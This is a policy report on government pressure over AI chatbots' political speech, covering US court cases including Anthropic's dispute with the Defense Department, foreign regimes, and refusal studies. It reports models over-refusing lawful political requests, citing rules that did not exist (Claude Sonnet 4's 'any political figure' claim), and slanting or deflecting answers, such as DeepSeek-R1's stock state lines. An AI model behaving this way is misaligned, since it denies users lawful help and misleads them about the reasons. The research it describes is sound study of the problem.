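The leading recent case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how social networks moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that the government may not "un-bias" private expression to get a balance it prefers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argues that a developer makes the same kind of editorial choice when it decides what its model should say. Public Knowledge and its co-signers compare the proposal to a rule requiring a newspaper editor with an undisclosed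 ideological aim to change the paper or print a prominent disclaimer that satisfies a federal agency. They accept that the 2025 order "may well be permissible" for the government's own purchases, but they object to extending its list of disfavoured ideas to the private market. They point out that a later commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or climate science.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. This is a good answer for advertising, but a much weaker one for a promise that the FTC infers only from the fact that a product answers questions, since it could infer the same promise from every newspaper and encyclopedia. The disclosure option doesn't solve the problem either because, as the ACLU points out, appeals courts have ruled against making companies explain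 their views on contested political topics.

The critics' case is strong but not certain. *Moody* concerned posts that people had written, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech. The ACLU also cites two trial court decisions that protect AI-generated political speech, but those cases concerned people who used AI to express themselves, which is easier to defend as speech than a chatbot's answers.

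The ACLU regards software's ranking of job applicants as conduct rather than speech, and states may forbid employers to discriminate whether a person or a program does the ranking. On that view, Colorado isn't forcing a model to state falsehoods when it regulates hiring decisions. It is unclear how the same reasoning applies when a developer changes a general-purpose chatbot to reduce its legal risk in hiring, because the change may also affect answers unrelated to jobs.

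The government also faces limits when it acts as a customer. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight HIV. The government could decide what its money paid for but could not make the groups profess a belief as their own. The 2025 order mostly stays within this limit because its terms apply to the model an agency buys, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A vendor might still train one model to meet the federal terms and sell it to everyone because that is cheaper, though it could instead add separate instructions for government customers on top of the same model.

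### Anthropic's two restrictions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, also began with contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic let the military do things that its ordinary terms forbid, such as offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. The department accepted those terms in July 2025, when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

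That autumn the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it argued that AI makes possible kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He also mentioned the opposite option of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

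The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designations followed in early March. Hickey (2026) reports in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that on March 9 the company asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review one of them. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the written determination, dated March 3, until March 19.

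### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so two courts heard the dispute.

| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply-chain law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to pause it |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, with one of three judges dissenting |
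| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

According to MeriTalk, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military technology during a war, and refused to pause the designation.

The California judge, Rita Lin, found little support for the claim of a security risk. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The department had suggested that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but it backed away from this in court. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through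 the press". Lin ruled that the government's actions were retaliation for protected speech, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority saw a real operational risk. It pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also recently disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more AI regulation.

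This disagreement is partly about what counts as a restriction. Lin found that the limits on surveillance and weapons were purely contractual, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. She also found that the version of Claude that had refused requests from a federal health agency was the commercial one, not the one built for national security, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the fact that training can make any version of Claude refuse a task.

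Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's account of his motive, because he tied his threat to the contract clause. But that motive doesn't explain why he forbade contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, since a customer can change suppliers without such a ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the government's lawyers later narrowed the ban, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. While the government was defending the designation, it was also discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

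The D.C. Circuit's ruling covers only the department's supply chain, but its reasoning could affect other AI developers. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that somebody may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. An openly stated contract term doesn't look much like sabotage. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so officials might now be able to apply the supply-chain-risk label to any of them.

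Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August decision. Anthropic was weighing its options after the September decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

### When the state wants a safeguard removed

The Defense Department demanded fewer limits on its own use of Claude. One of the limits it wanted removed protected Americans from surveillance by their government. This was not a viewpoint requirement, because the department did not ask for different answers about race, history or the president. Pressure on an operator is usually for a stricter filter or more reports about users, but here the department pressed a company to give up a rule that could have impeded political control.

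The administration's defenders see the dispute as a question of who is in charge. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters can remove the officials who set military policy, but not Anthropic's managers. The clause the department wanted would still have excluded illegal surveillance.

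The government's objection to Anthropic's restriction is a good reason to buy from another vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in the D.C. Circuit that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. It is harder to say what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. Other vendors also limit what Anthropic's restriction could achieve, because a government that wants to use AI for surveillance can choose a supplier that doesn't forbid it.

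### The White House accord and its auditors

Four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

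None of these reported terms concerns a model's political views. The standards could still include a political criterion, and the companies will hire their auditors before seeing the standards. If the standards require two people to approve every change to a system prompt, an auditor can check the company's records without judging what the prompt says. But if they borrow "ideological neutrality" from the purchasing order, the auditor will have to decide which answers are neutral, and the condition will apply to models that the government has not bought.

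A company might find this harder to challenge than a law, since it had agreed to the accord voluntarily. The Supreme Court lets people sue over informal government pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held that a New York regulator could not coerce insurers into cutting ties with a gun-rights group because of the group's views. But the company would have to show a threat, and officials rarely make one as openly as Hegseth did.

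## How other countries' rules compare

Governments can control what chatbots say about politics without passing an AI law. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) reports on research covering 12 countries and regions, where governments often used older rules, such as laws on national security or anti-state propaganda. The research comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, which published reports on the subject in 2025 and 2026.

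*That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025) ranked six jurisdictions by how well their laws and public policies protect speech made with AI. It assessed rules on elections and political speech, hate speech, defamation, sexual content and copyright against international human rights law. The United States came first with 93.8 percent, followed by the European Union (91.3), Brazil (85.8), South Korea (70), India (58.5) and China (12).

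These scores depend on judgement, so the 2.5-point gap between the United States and the EU means very little, but the 79-point gap between the EU and China is harder to dismiss. The ranking came out before the FTC's proposal on hidden aims and the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which might have lowered the American score.

In *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, describes most recent rules on AI-generated content as narrow responses to real problems such as impersonation and harassment, though officials abused some of them to restrict speech. A survey of AI laws alone would therefore miss much of the danger.

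### Vietnam's laws against anti-state material

Article 117 of Vietnam's Penal Code punishes people who make, keep or spread material against the state. The usual sentence is 5 to 12 years in prison, and serious cases can bring 20. The article does not mention AI, but someone who has a chatbot write a leaflet against the Communist Party and then posts it has still spread the material. Article 331, on "abusing democratic freedoms", carries up to seven years.

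Vietnam also has an AI law, in force since March 2026, which bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. The state can use the older laws against ordinary criticism. The police and courts that interpret those laws are not independent of the Communist Party, the only legal party. Legal Initiatives for Vietnam (2024), a civil society group, argues that the government keeps its internet laws vague so that officials can interpret them as they like. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Vietnam* (2026), party-controlled courts continue to sentence people who advocate free speech online.

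Vietnam requires companies to store user data in the country and give it to the government on request, according to Project88's *New restrictions on freedom of expression in Vietnam* (2025). If the rule covers a chatbot provider, the data could include users' conversations.

The police could even start with a text and look for its author. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American case in which an anonymous suspect shared ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer, and the government then sought the identity of whoever typed them. The case concerned child safety, and Abdalla considers the request appropriately narrow. In Vietnam, the police could make a similar request to find out who wrote a poem about the party leader.

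Vietnam's known enforcement against companies concerns social media. Global Voices' *How tech companies enable censorship in Vietnam* (2024) shows a Facebook post blocked in Vietnam and captioned "Secretary-President To on the tightrope", a reference to the country's leader, Tô Lâm. No comparable order against a chatbot provider is publicly known. However, Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #10* (2026) reports that Vietnam's Communist Party is preparing to use AI to spread propaganda and remove content that violates its guidelines.

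### Russia's test of "traditional values"

Russia has written a political test into its AI law. President Putin signed the law in July 2026, and it took effect on September 1. The law creates two official statuses for large models, "sovereign" and "national" (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026, *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*). To get either, a model must conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage of development, while a national one may include foreign open-source components.

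A 2022 presidential decree lists the values, which include patriotism, strong families, collectivism and historical memory, as well as human rights. The government plans to turn the list into a benchmark, although it is not clear how a chatbot would demonstrate "the priority of the spiritual over the material", which is also on the list.

The law leaves the procedure to a government resolution, which ministers had not adopted by early October. The digital ministry is drafting it with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and the agency for technical security and export control. Under the proposed scheme, as Kuteynikov and Popovets describe it:

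1. A developer discloses how its model is built and how its filters work.
2. An accredited laboratory tests the model's answers and tries to get past its safeguards.
3. The digital ministry decides whether the model passes.

The second step would make the Russian test harder than the Chinese standard, which uses plain questions. But the Russian test applies only to models whose developers want official status. According to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, these provisions are due to take effect on March 1, 2027. Developers who pass can get state support and may train on publicly available copyrighted works without infringing copyright.

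The law could become much closer to a licensing system without any change to its text. The government can decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed, for example in government information systems (Interfax, 2026). If ministers added schools, banks and search engines, a model that failed the values test would lose much of the Russian market.

The law's definition of a large model is also broad. It starts at 1 billion parameters, and a model that size can run on a laptop. Training one on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

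Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that businesses criticised the first draft, but the reference to traditional values remained. The leading Russian developers are in a poor position to resist. Kuteynikov and Popovets name four (Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS) and point out that all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill.

Several of these companies' models are built on Chinese ones. Yandex, for example, built one using the weights of a Qwen model from Alibaba. A "national" model could therefore pass a test of Russian values and still retain some of Alibaba's political training, unless the Russian developer removed it.

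Nobody can have failed the test yet, but there has been informal pressure. In 2023 Sergei Mironov, who leads a party in parliament, asked prosecutors to examine Sber's image generator over pictures he considered hostile to Russia. Russia also has older laws that could apply to anyone who publishes a chatbot's answer about the war in Ukraine, including one that punishes "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison.

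### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said publicly that the answer violated India's internet rules and criminal law. He cited Rule 3(1)(b) of the 2021 IT Rules, which requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting several kinds of unlawful content.

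On March 1 the technology ministry issued an advisory requiring platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to make sure their models did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. After start-ups and investors objected, Chandrasekhar said start-ups were exempt, and on March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for warning labels instead of permission.

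An advisory is not a law, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to demand permission. But the advisory still has some force, because a platform that ignores the IT Rules can lose its "safe harbour", the protection from liability for what its users post.

Google said it had worked quickly to address the Gemini answer, and in March 2024 it announced that Gemini would not answer many election questions in India. The dispute may have influenced that decision, but Google had already announced similar limits in December 2023 for the American election.

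India still has no dedicated AI law. In February 2026, along with its labelling rules, it cut the time platforms have to remove content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. The shorter deadline helps people whose faces appear in fake pornographic videos, but it gives a company far too little time to work out whether an order against a political satire is lawful, so the company will probably comply. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that India's rules risked the removal of lawful speech and selective enforcement.

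The clearest recent case of enforcement against a chatbot concerned a defined harm, sexualised images of women. In January 2026 the ministry gave X 72 hours to act on such images made by Grok, and X removed thousands of items.

Indian courts have ruled both for and against official control of online speech. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let a government unit label online news about the government as false. A year later another high court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a portal that officials use to send removal orders to platforms.

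### Turkey and Grok's insults

The best-documented case of a state blocking a chatbot's political answers under an older law is in Turkey. In July 2025, X users got Grok to produce vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the republic's founder. The Ankara prosecutor opened an investigation, and within a day a court blocked access to about 50 of Grok's posts on public-order grounds.

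Under Article 299 of the Turkish Penal Code, insulting the president carries one to four years in prison. Turkey's law on internet publications lets judges block content quickly, usually before anyone has argued against the block. Neither law was written for AI. Vesteinsson reports that Turkey routinely arrests and imprisons people for what they write online, particularly criticism of Erdoğan.

The UN Human Rights Committee says in its general comment that public figures, including heads of state, may legitimately be criticized, and that insults to them do not by themselves justify penalties. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him under Article 299, which makes it a crime to insult the president. The court told Turkey to bring the law into line with the European Convention on Human Rights, but Turkey kept the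 article.

### Europe's duties on illegal content and systemic risk

The Digital Services Act, one of two relevant EU laws, covers online platforms and search engines, including chatbots built into them. Services must give people a way to report illegal content. Article 3 defines this as anything that violates EU law or the law of a member state, as long as the national law complies with EU law. What counts as illegal therefore depends partly on the laws passed by 27 national parliaments.

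Under Articles 34 and 35, the biggest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include the spread of illegal content. They also include harm to elections, public debate and public security, which legal speech might contribute to. The measures must be reasonable and proportionate, and the service must consider their effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission supervises compliance and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

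Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. These include risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks that developers who sign it must always address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which is the most relevant of the four to political speech.

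By the end of 2025, the European Commission had fined X once under the Digital Services Act. The €120 million fine was for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's sexualised images. In August 2026 it gained the power to fine developers for breaching Article 55 of the AI Act. No public decision so far concerns a model's political opinions.

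### The regimes side by side

| | Source of the duty | What it forbids or requires | Who defines it | Testing before release | Services covered | Penalty | Independent appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures, 2023 | Uphold core socialist values; no incitement to subversion | Internet regulator | Yes, by the company and the regulator | Public generative AI services; tests only for those that can influence opinion | Suspension, and penalties under other laws | No |
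| Russia | AI law, 2026 | Conform to "traditional values" and Russian law | The government, with help from the security service | Planned, in accredited laboratories | Models seeking official status | No status, state support or access to reserved markets | Courts exist but are not reliably independent |
| Vietnam | Penal Code and cybersecurity law | No material against the state | Police and party-controlled courts | No political test known | People who make or spread material; online services | Up to 20 years in prison for people; blocking for content | No |
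| Turkey | Penal Code and internet law | No insults to the president | Prosecutors and judges | No | People who publish insults; online services | One to four years in prison; blocking | Partly, through the European Court of Human Rights |
| India | IT Act and 2021 rules | Remove unlawful content within three hours of an order | Ministries and courts | Permission demanded for two weeks in 2024 | Online platforms; how far standalone chatbots count is unsettled | Loss of safe harbour; blocking | Yes |
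| EU, platforms | Digital Services Act | Act on illegal content; the largest services must reduce systemic risks | National parliaments, EU lawmakers and the Commission | Risk assessment for important new features, without approval | Online platforms and search engines | Up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| EU, models | AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission, guided by a code | By the developer, without approval | The most powerful general-purpose models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
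| United States | Purchasing order, 2025 | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | The agency that buys the model | Not required | Language models that federal agencies buy | Loss of the contract and removal costs | Yes |

China and Russia both mandate a viewpoint by requiring models to reflect values chosen by the state. China makes this a condition of offering a chatbot to the public, and Russia makes it a condition of official status. China also bans some criticism outright.

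Vietnam and Turkey ban criticism that officials consider hostile or insulting. A developer can comply with such a ban by having its model refuse to produce that criticism. A rule that mandates a viewpoint also shapes the answers the model does give.

Most of the European and Indian duties concern defined harms, such as fake pornography or incitement to violence, so a judge can compare a particular picture or post with the definition. The EU's systemic-risk duties fit this category less well, because no statute defines exactly when an answer harms public debate.

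The American order is a condition on government purchases, so a developer that dislikes its terms can still sell the same model to everyone else. Russia's rule looks a bit similar, as long as the reserved market stays small. But an American vendor mainly has to disclose how its model works, while a Russian developer would have to pass a state test of the model's values.

### Do European rules belong with authoritarian ones?

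Critics of the EU compare the vagueness of "systemic risk" with that of China's rules. In a 2024 interview with the journalist Keary, Calvet-Bademunt said safety can serve as an excuse for censorship. His first example was China's ban on content that undermines core socialist values. He then warned that the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks could affect what chatbots say about Israel and the Palestinians, or about Russia and Ukraine.

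This could happen without any official asking for it. A developer may be unsure whether a blunt answer about Gaza counts as a risk to society. A fine could reach 3 percent of its turnover, while a bland answer has almost no downside. The code of practice reduces the uncertainty, but developers following it also have to look for risks beyond the four it names. The Commission, which decides whether a developer has done enough, is a political body that proposes laws, not a neutral umpire like a court.

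Some national laws make the critics' case stronger. Under Section 188 of Germany's criminal code, insulting a politician in a way that could seriously hinder their public work carries up to three years in prison. On paper, that law isn't very far from Turkey's Article 299. In November 2024, police searched the home of a Bavarian man suspected of sharing a meme that called the economy minister, Robert Habeck, a moron. The Digital Services Act relies on national law to define illegal content, so a post like that can count as illegal under the Act.

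European defenders reply that critics use "censorship" too loosely. *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, contrasts Iran's internet blackout with British action against Grok's sexualised deepfakes. The comparison is fair for deepfakes, which have identifiable victims, but it is less useful for judging risks to "public debate", where the harm is diffuse and people disagree about what it is.

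European authorities have to justify a restriction on speech to judges who can overrule them. The principle of proportionality requires them to show that the measure has a legitimate aim, that a milder one would not work, and that it does not restrict free expression excessively. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS newsletter 2026-3* (2026) reports a case in which Serbian courts had ordered a political activist to pay damages for criticising a minister online. In January 2026, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that this violated her freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights.

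Serbia is outside the EU, but like all EU members it is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Turkey is bound by it too, yet its government has ignored some of the European Court of Human Rights' rulings. A treaty and an international court aren't enough when a government does that, so most of the protection has to come from domestic judges.

In the same week of July 2025, Grok insulted both Erdoğan and Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk, so the two countries' responses can be compared directly. In Turkey, a court blocked the posts almost at once. In Poland, Index on Censorship (2025) quotes the digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, as saying "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". That is an alarming position for a minister to take, since people use chatbots to write and read political speech. But Gawkowski responded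 by complaining to the European Commission, which has not penalised X over the insults.

One episode isn't conclusive, and Turkey's government is far more repressive than Poland's in other ways. Still, the episode is consistent with the think tank's ranking. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues call the systemic-risk provisions poorly defined, yet they place the EU second of six and far above China. Their criticism is a good reason to narrow the provisions, but it doesn't show that the EU runs a system like China's, where a chatbot needs state clearance before the public can use it.

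A more serious worry is that other countries will copy the EU's rules. South Korea has already modelled an AI law on the EU's, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, and a government with obedient courts could adopt the phrase "systemic risk" and apply it to its critics. Only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free, according to Hendrix and Jahangir's *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (2026). In most other countries, the judicial review that limits the EU's vague terms would be weaker or missing.

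Even in Europe, judicial review protects companies better than it protects users. A developer fined by the Commission can challenge the fine in court. A user whose post is removed from a platform is entitled to a reason and can contest the removal. But if a developer trains its model to give more cautious answers about a war, users have no decision to appeal, because no post was removed and no official issued an order.

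## What tests show about political refusals

Outsiders can't see why a chatbot gave a cautious answer, but they can send it the same request about two governments, or in two languages, and compare the results. Researchers who do this often find large differences but have had much less success explaining them.

### Protest flyers about ten governments

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an expert body that rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta pays for the Board through a trust, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research. The paper compares five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that rarely or never do (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

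In each place the Board picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general. It made seven requests about each target:

- two for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical poem);
- three for a yes-or-no opinion, on whether the target was doing a good job and whether there were good reasons to support it or protest against it;
- two for material about violence against the target (a theoretical justification and a violent satire).

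Every model received each request five times, for a total of 10 × 10 × 4 × 7 × 5 = 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable answer. All requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address in March 2026. The models ran on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services without those services' optional safety filters, so the results describe the underlying models rather than the apps most people use. Answers that dodged the task, such as a "satirical" poem with no criticism in it, counted as refusals. Software sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample.

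The models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive states and 14 percent of those about the open ones. Refusal rates for the other requests were almost the same for both groups. The models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time and refused more than 90 percent of requests about violence.

The averages hide big differences between models:

| Model | Critical material refused, open states | Critical material refused, restrictive states |
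|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 percent | 24 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 percent | 30 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 percent | 30 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 percent | 35 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 percent | 59 percent |

Judging from the averages, the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused roughly 45 percent and 65 percent between them. Google makes one model with no gap and another with one of the larger gaps, so a developer can evidently avoid the problem.

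Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, Thailand's king and Saudi Arabia's crown prince. It wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. But it refused four of five against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Taiwan doesn't punish such flyers, so local law alone can't explain the models' refusals.

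### Rules that don't seem to exist

Some refusals came with reasons. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarch a crime, even though the user appeared to be in Australia. Other refusals cited the safety of protesters or the sensitivity of the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 refused a request for a flyer about Turkey's president and gave a general rule as the reason: "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such rule existed, and the flyers about Trump and King Charles show that the model didn't follow one.

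A model produces its explanation by predicting text, like the rest of its answer, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the refusal. A reply that cites Thai law doesn't show that anyone at Google told the model to enforce it. The invented rules still do harm, because a user who believes a rule covers every leader has no reason to suspect unequal treatment.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive states than in the open ones. Much of this looks like concern for the user. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive states, 57 percent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of the 145 such answers about open states. Unlike the other models, the two DeepSeek models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese.

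### From refusal to slant

A test that counts only refusals can give a perfect score to a model whose answers are badly slanted. Slant is harder to spot than refusal because the model does answer, but favours one side in what it includes, leaves out or emphasises.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank behind the legal rankings, tested for both outright refusals and "soft moderation", in which a model answers but argues against what the user asked for. It gave eight models that the public can use through a website 64 lawful but controversial prompts each, on subjects such as elections and human rights. The models rarely refused outright, and did so less often than in a similar test in 2024. Grok 4 got a perfect score, while Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically refused the prompts. The think tank also found modest evidence of soft moderation.

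Most models were more willing to make an abstract argument than to write a social media post for the user. The Oversight Board similarly found that nearly all the models that refused anything were more reluctant to write flyers than poems. Developers may worry more about text that somebody could publish or take to a protest.

The think tank attributes the differences between models mainly to companies' design choices, because it thinks their training data probably doesn't vary much. It may be right, but it also found that no company discloses its training data, so outsiders can't check.

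### Four tests of Chinese models

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, drew their questions from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five models from Meta and OpenAI refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

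Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1. They collected about 10,000 prompts that R1 censored but that three American models treated as harmless. In 97.3 percent of these cases, instead of refusing, R1 gave a stock answer in line with the Chinese government's position, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship. The study doesn't measure how often R1 censors, because it kept only prompts that triggered censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that R1's written reasoning often mentions sensitive terms that its final answer omits.

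NIST, the US standards agency, measured slant directly in its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which scores a model by the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agree with. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China, so it would be good for an independent group to repeat the test.

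Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked AI models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities such as petitions. When the Chinese models didn't help in English, they mostly refused outright. In Chinese, they deflected 23 percent of requests, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. Here too, counting only refusals would make the Chinese-language answers look freer than they were.

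| | Version tested | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Mostly through developers' interfaces (APIs), not consumer apps | Chinese and English | 145 questions, usually asked 100 times each, to nine models |
| Naseh and colleagues | Downloadable model | Mainly English | About 10,030 prompts that triggered censorship |
| NIST | Model with downloadable weights | English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic | One new model, compared with four others |
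| Liu and colleagues | A mix, without separating added filters from training | English, then Chinese for the Chinese models | 228 prompts, to ten models |

### Telling a filter from training

A company can add a filter to its own website, but the filter doesn't travel with a model that people download. Comparing the two versions can therefore show how much of the censorship is in the model. Let *T* be the share of requests that the downloaded model refuses and *H* the share that the hosted service refuses. If the added controls block a share *F* of the answers the model would otherwise have given, then:

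H = T + (1 − T) × F, so F = (H − T) ÷ (1 − T)

Suppose the downloaded model refuses 30 of 100 questions and the website refuses 65. Training accounts for 30 of the website's refusals. The added controls block 35 of the remaining 70 answers, so *F* is 50 percent. The comparison works only if both versions come from the same release and get the same questions in the same language. Even then, *F* combines the effects of filters and any hidden instructions on the website.

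No published study seems to have done the full comparison, but for DeepSeek the evidence can be assembled from separate sources. Its app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers about Tiananmen and Taiwan, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), and the downloaded R1 model also censors without them. In the Oversight Board's test, DeepSeek's models refused about a third of the requests to criticize restrictive states. The models ran on other companies' servers, so DeepSeek's website filter can't have caused those refusals.

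Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence when a model can't be downloaded. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes instead of answers to some sensitive prompts, a sign that a filter had blocked them before they reached the model.

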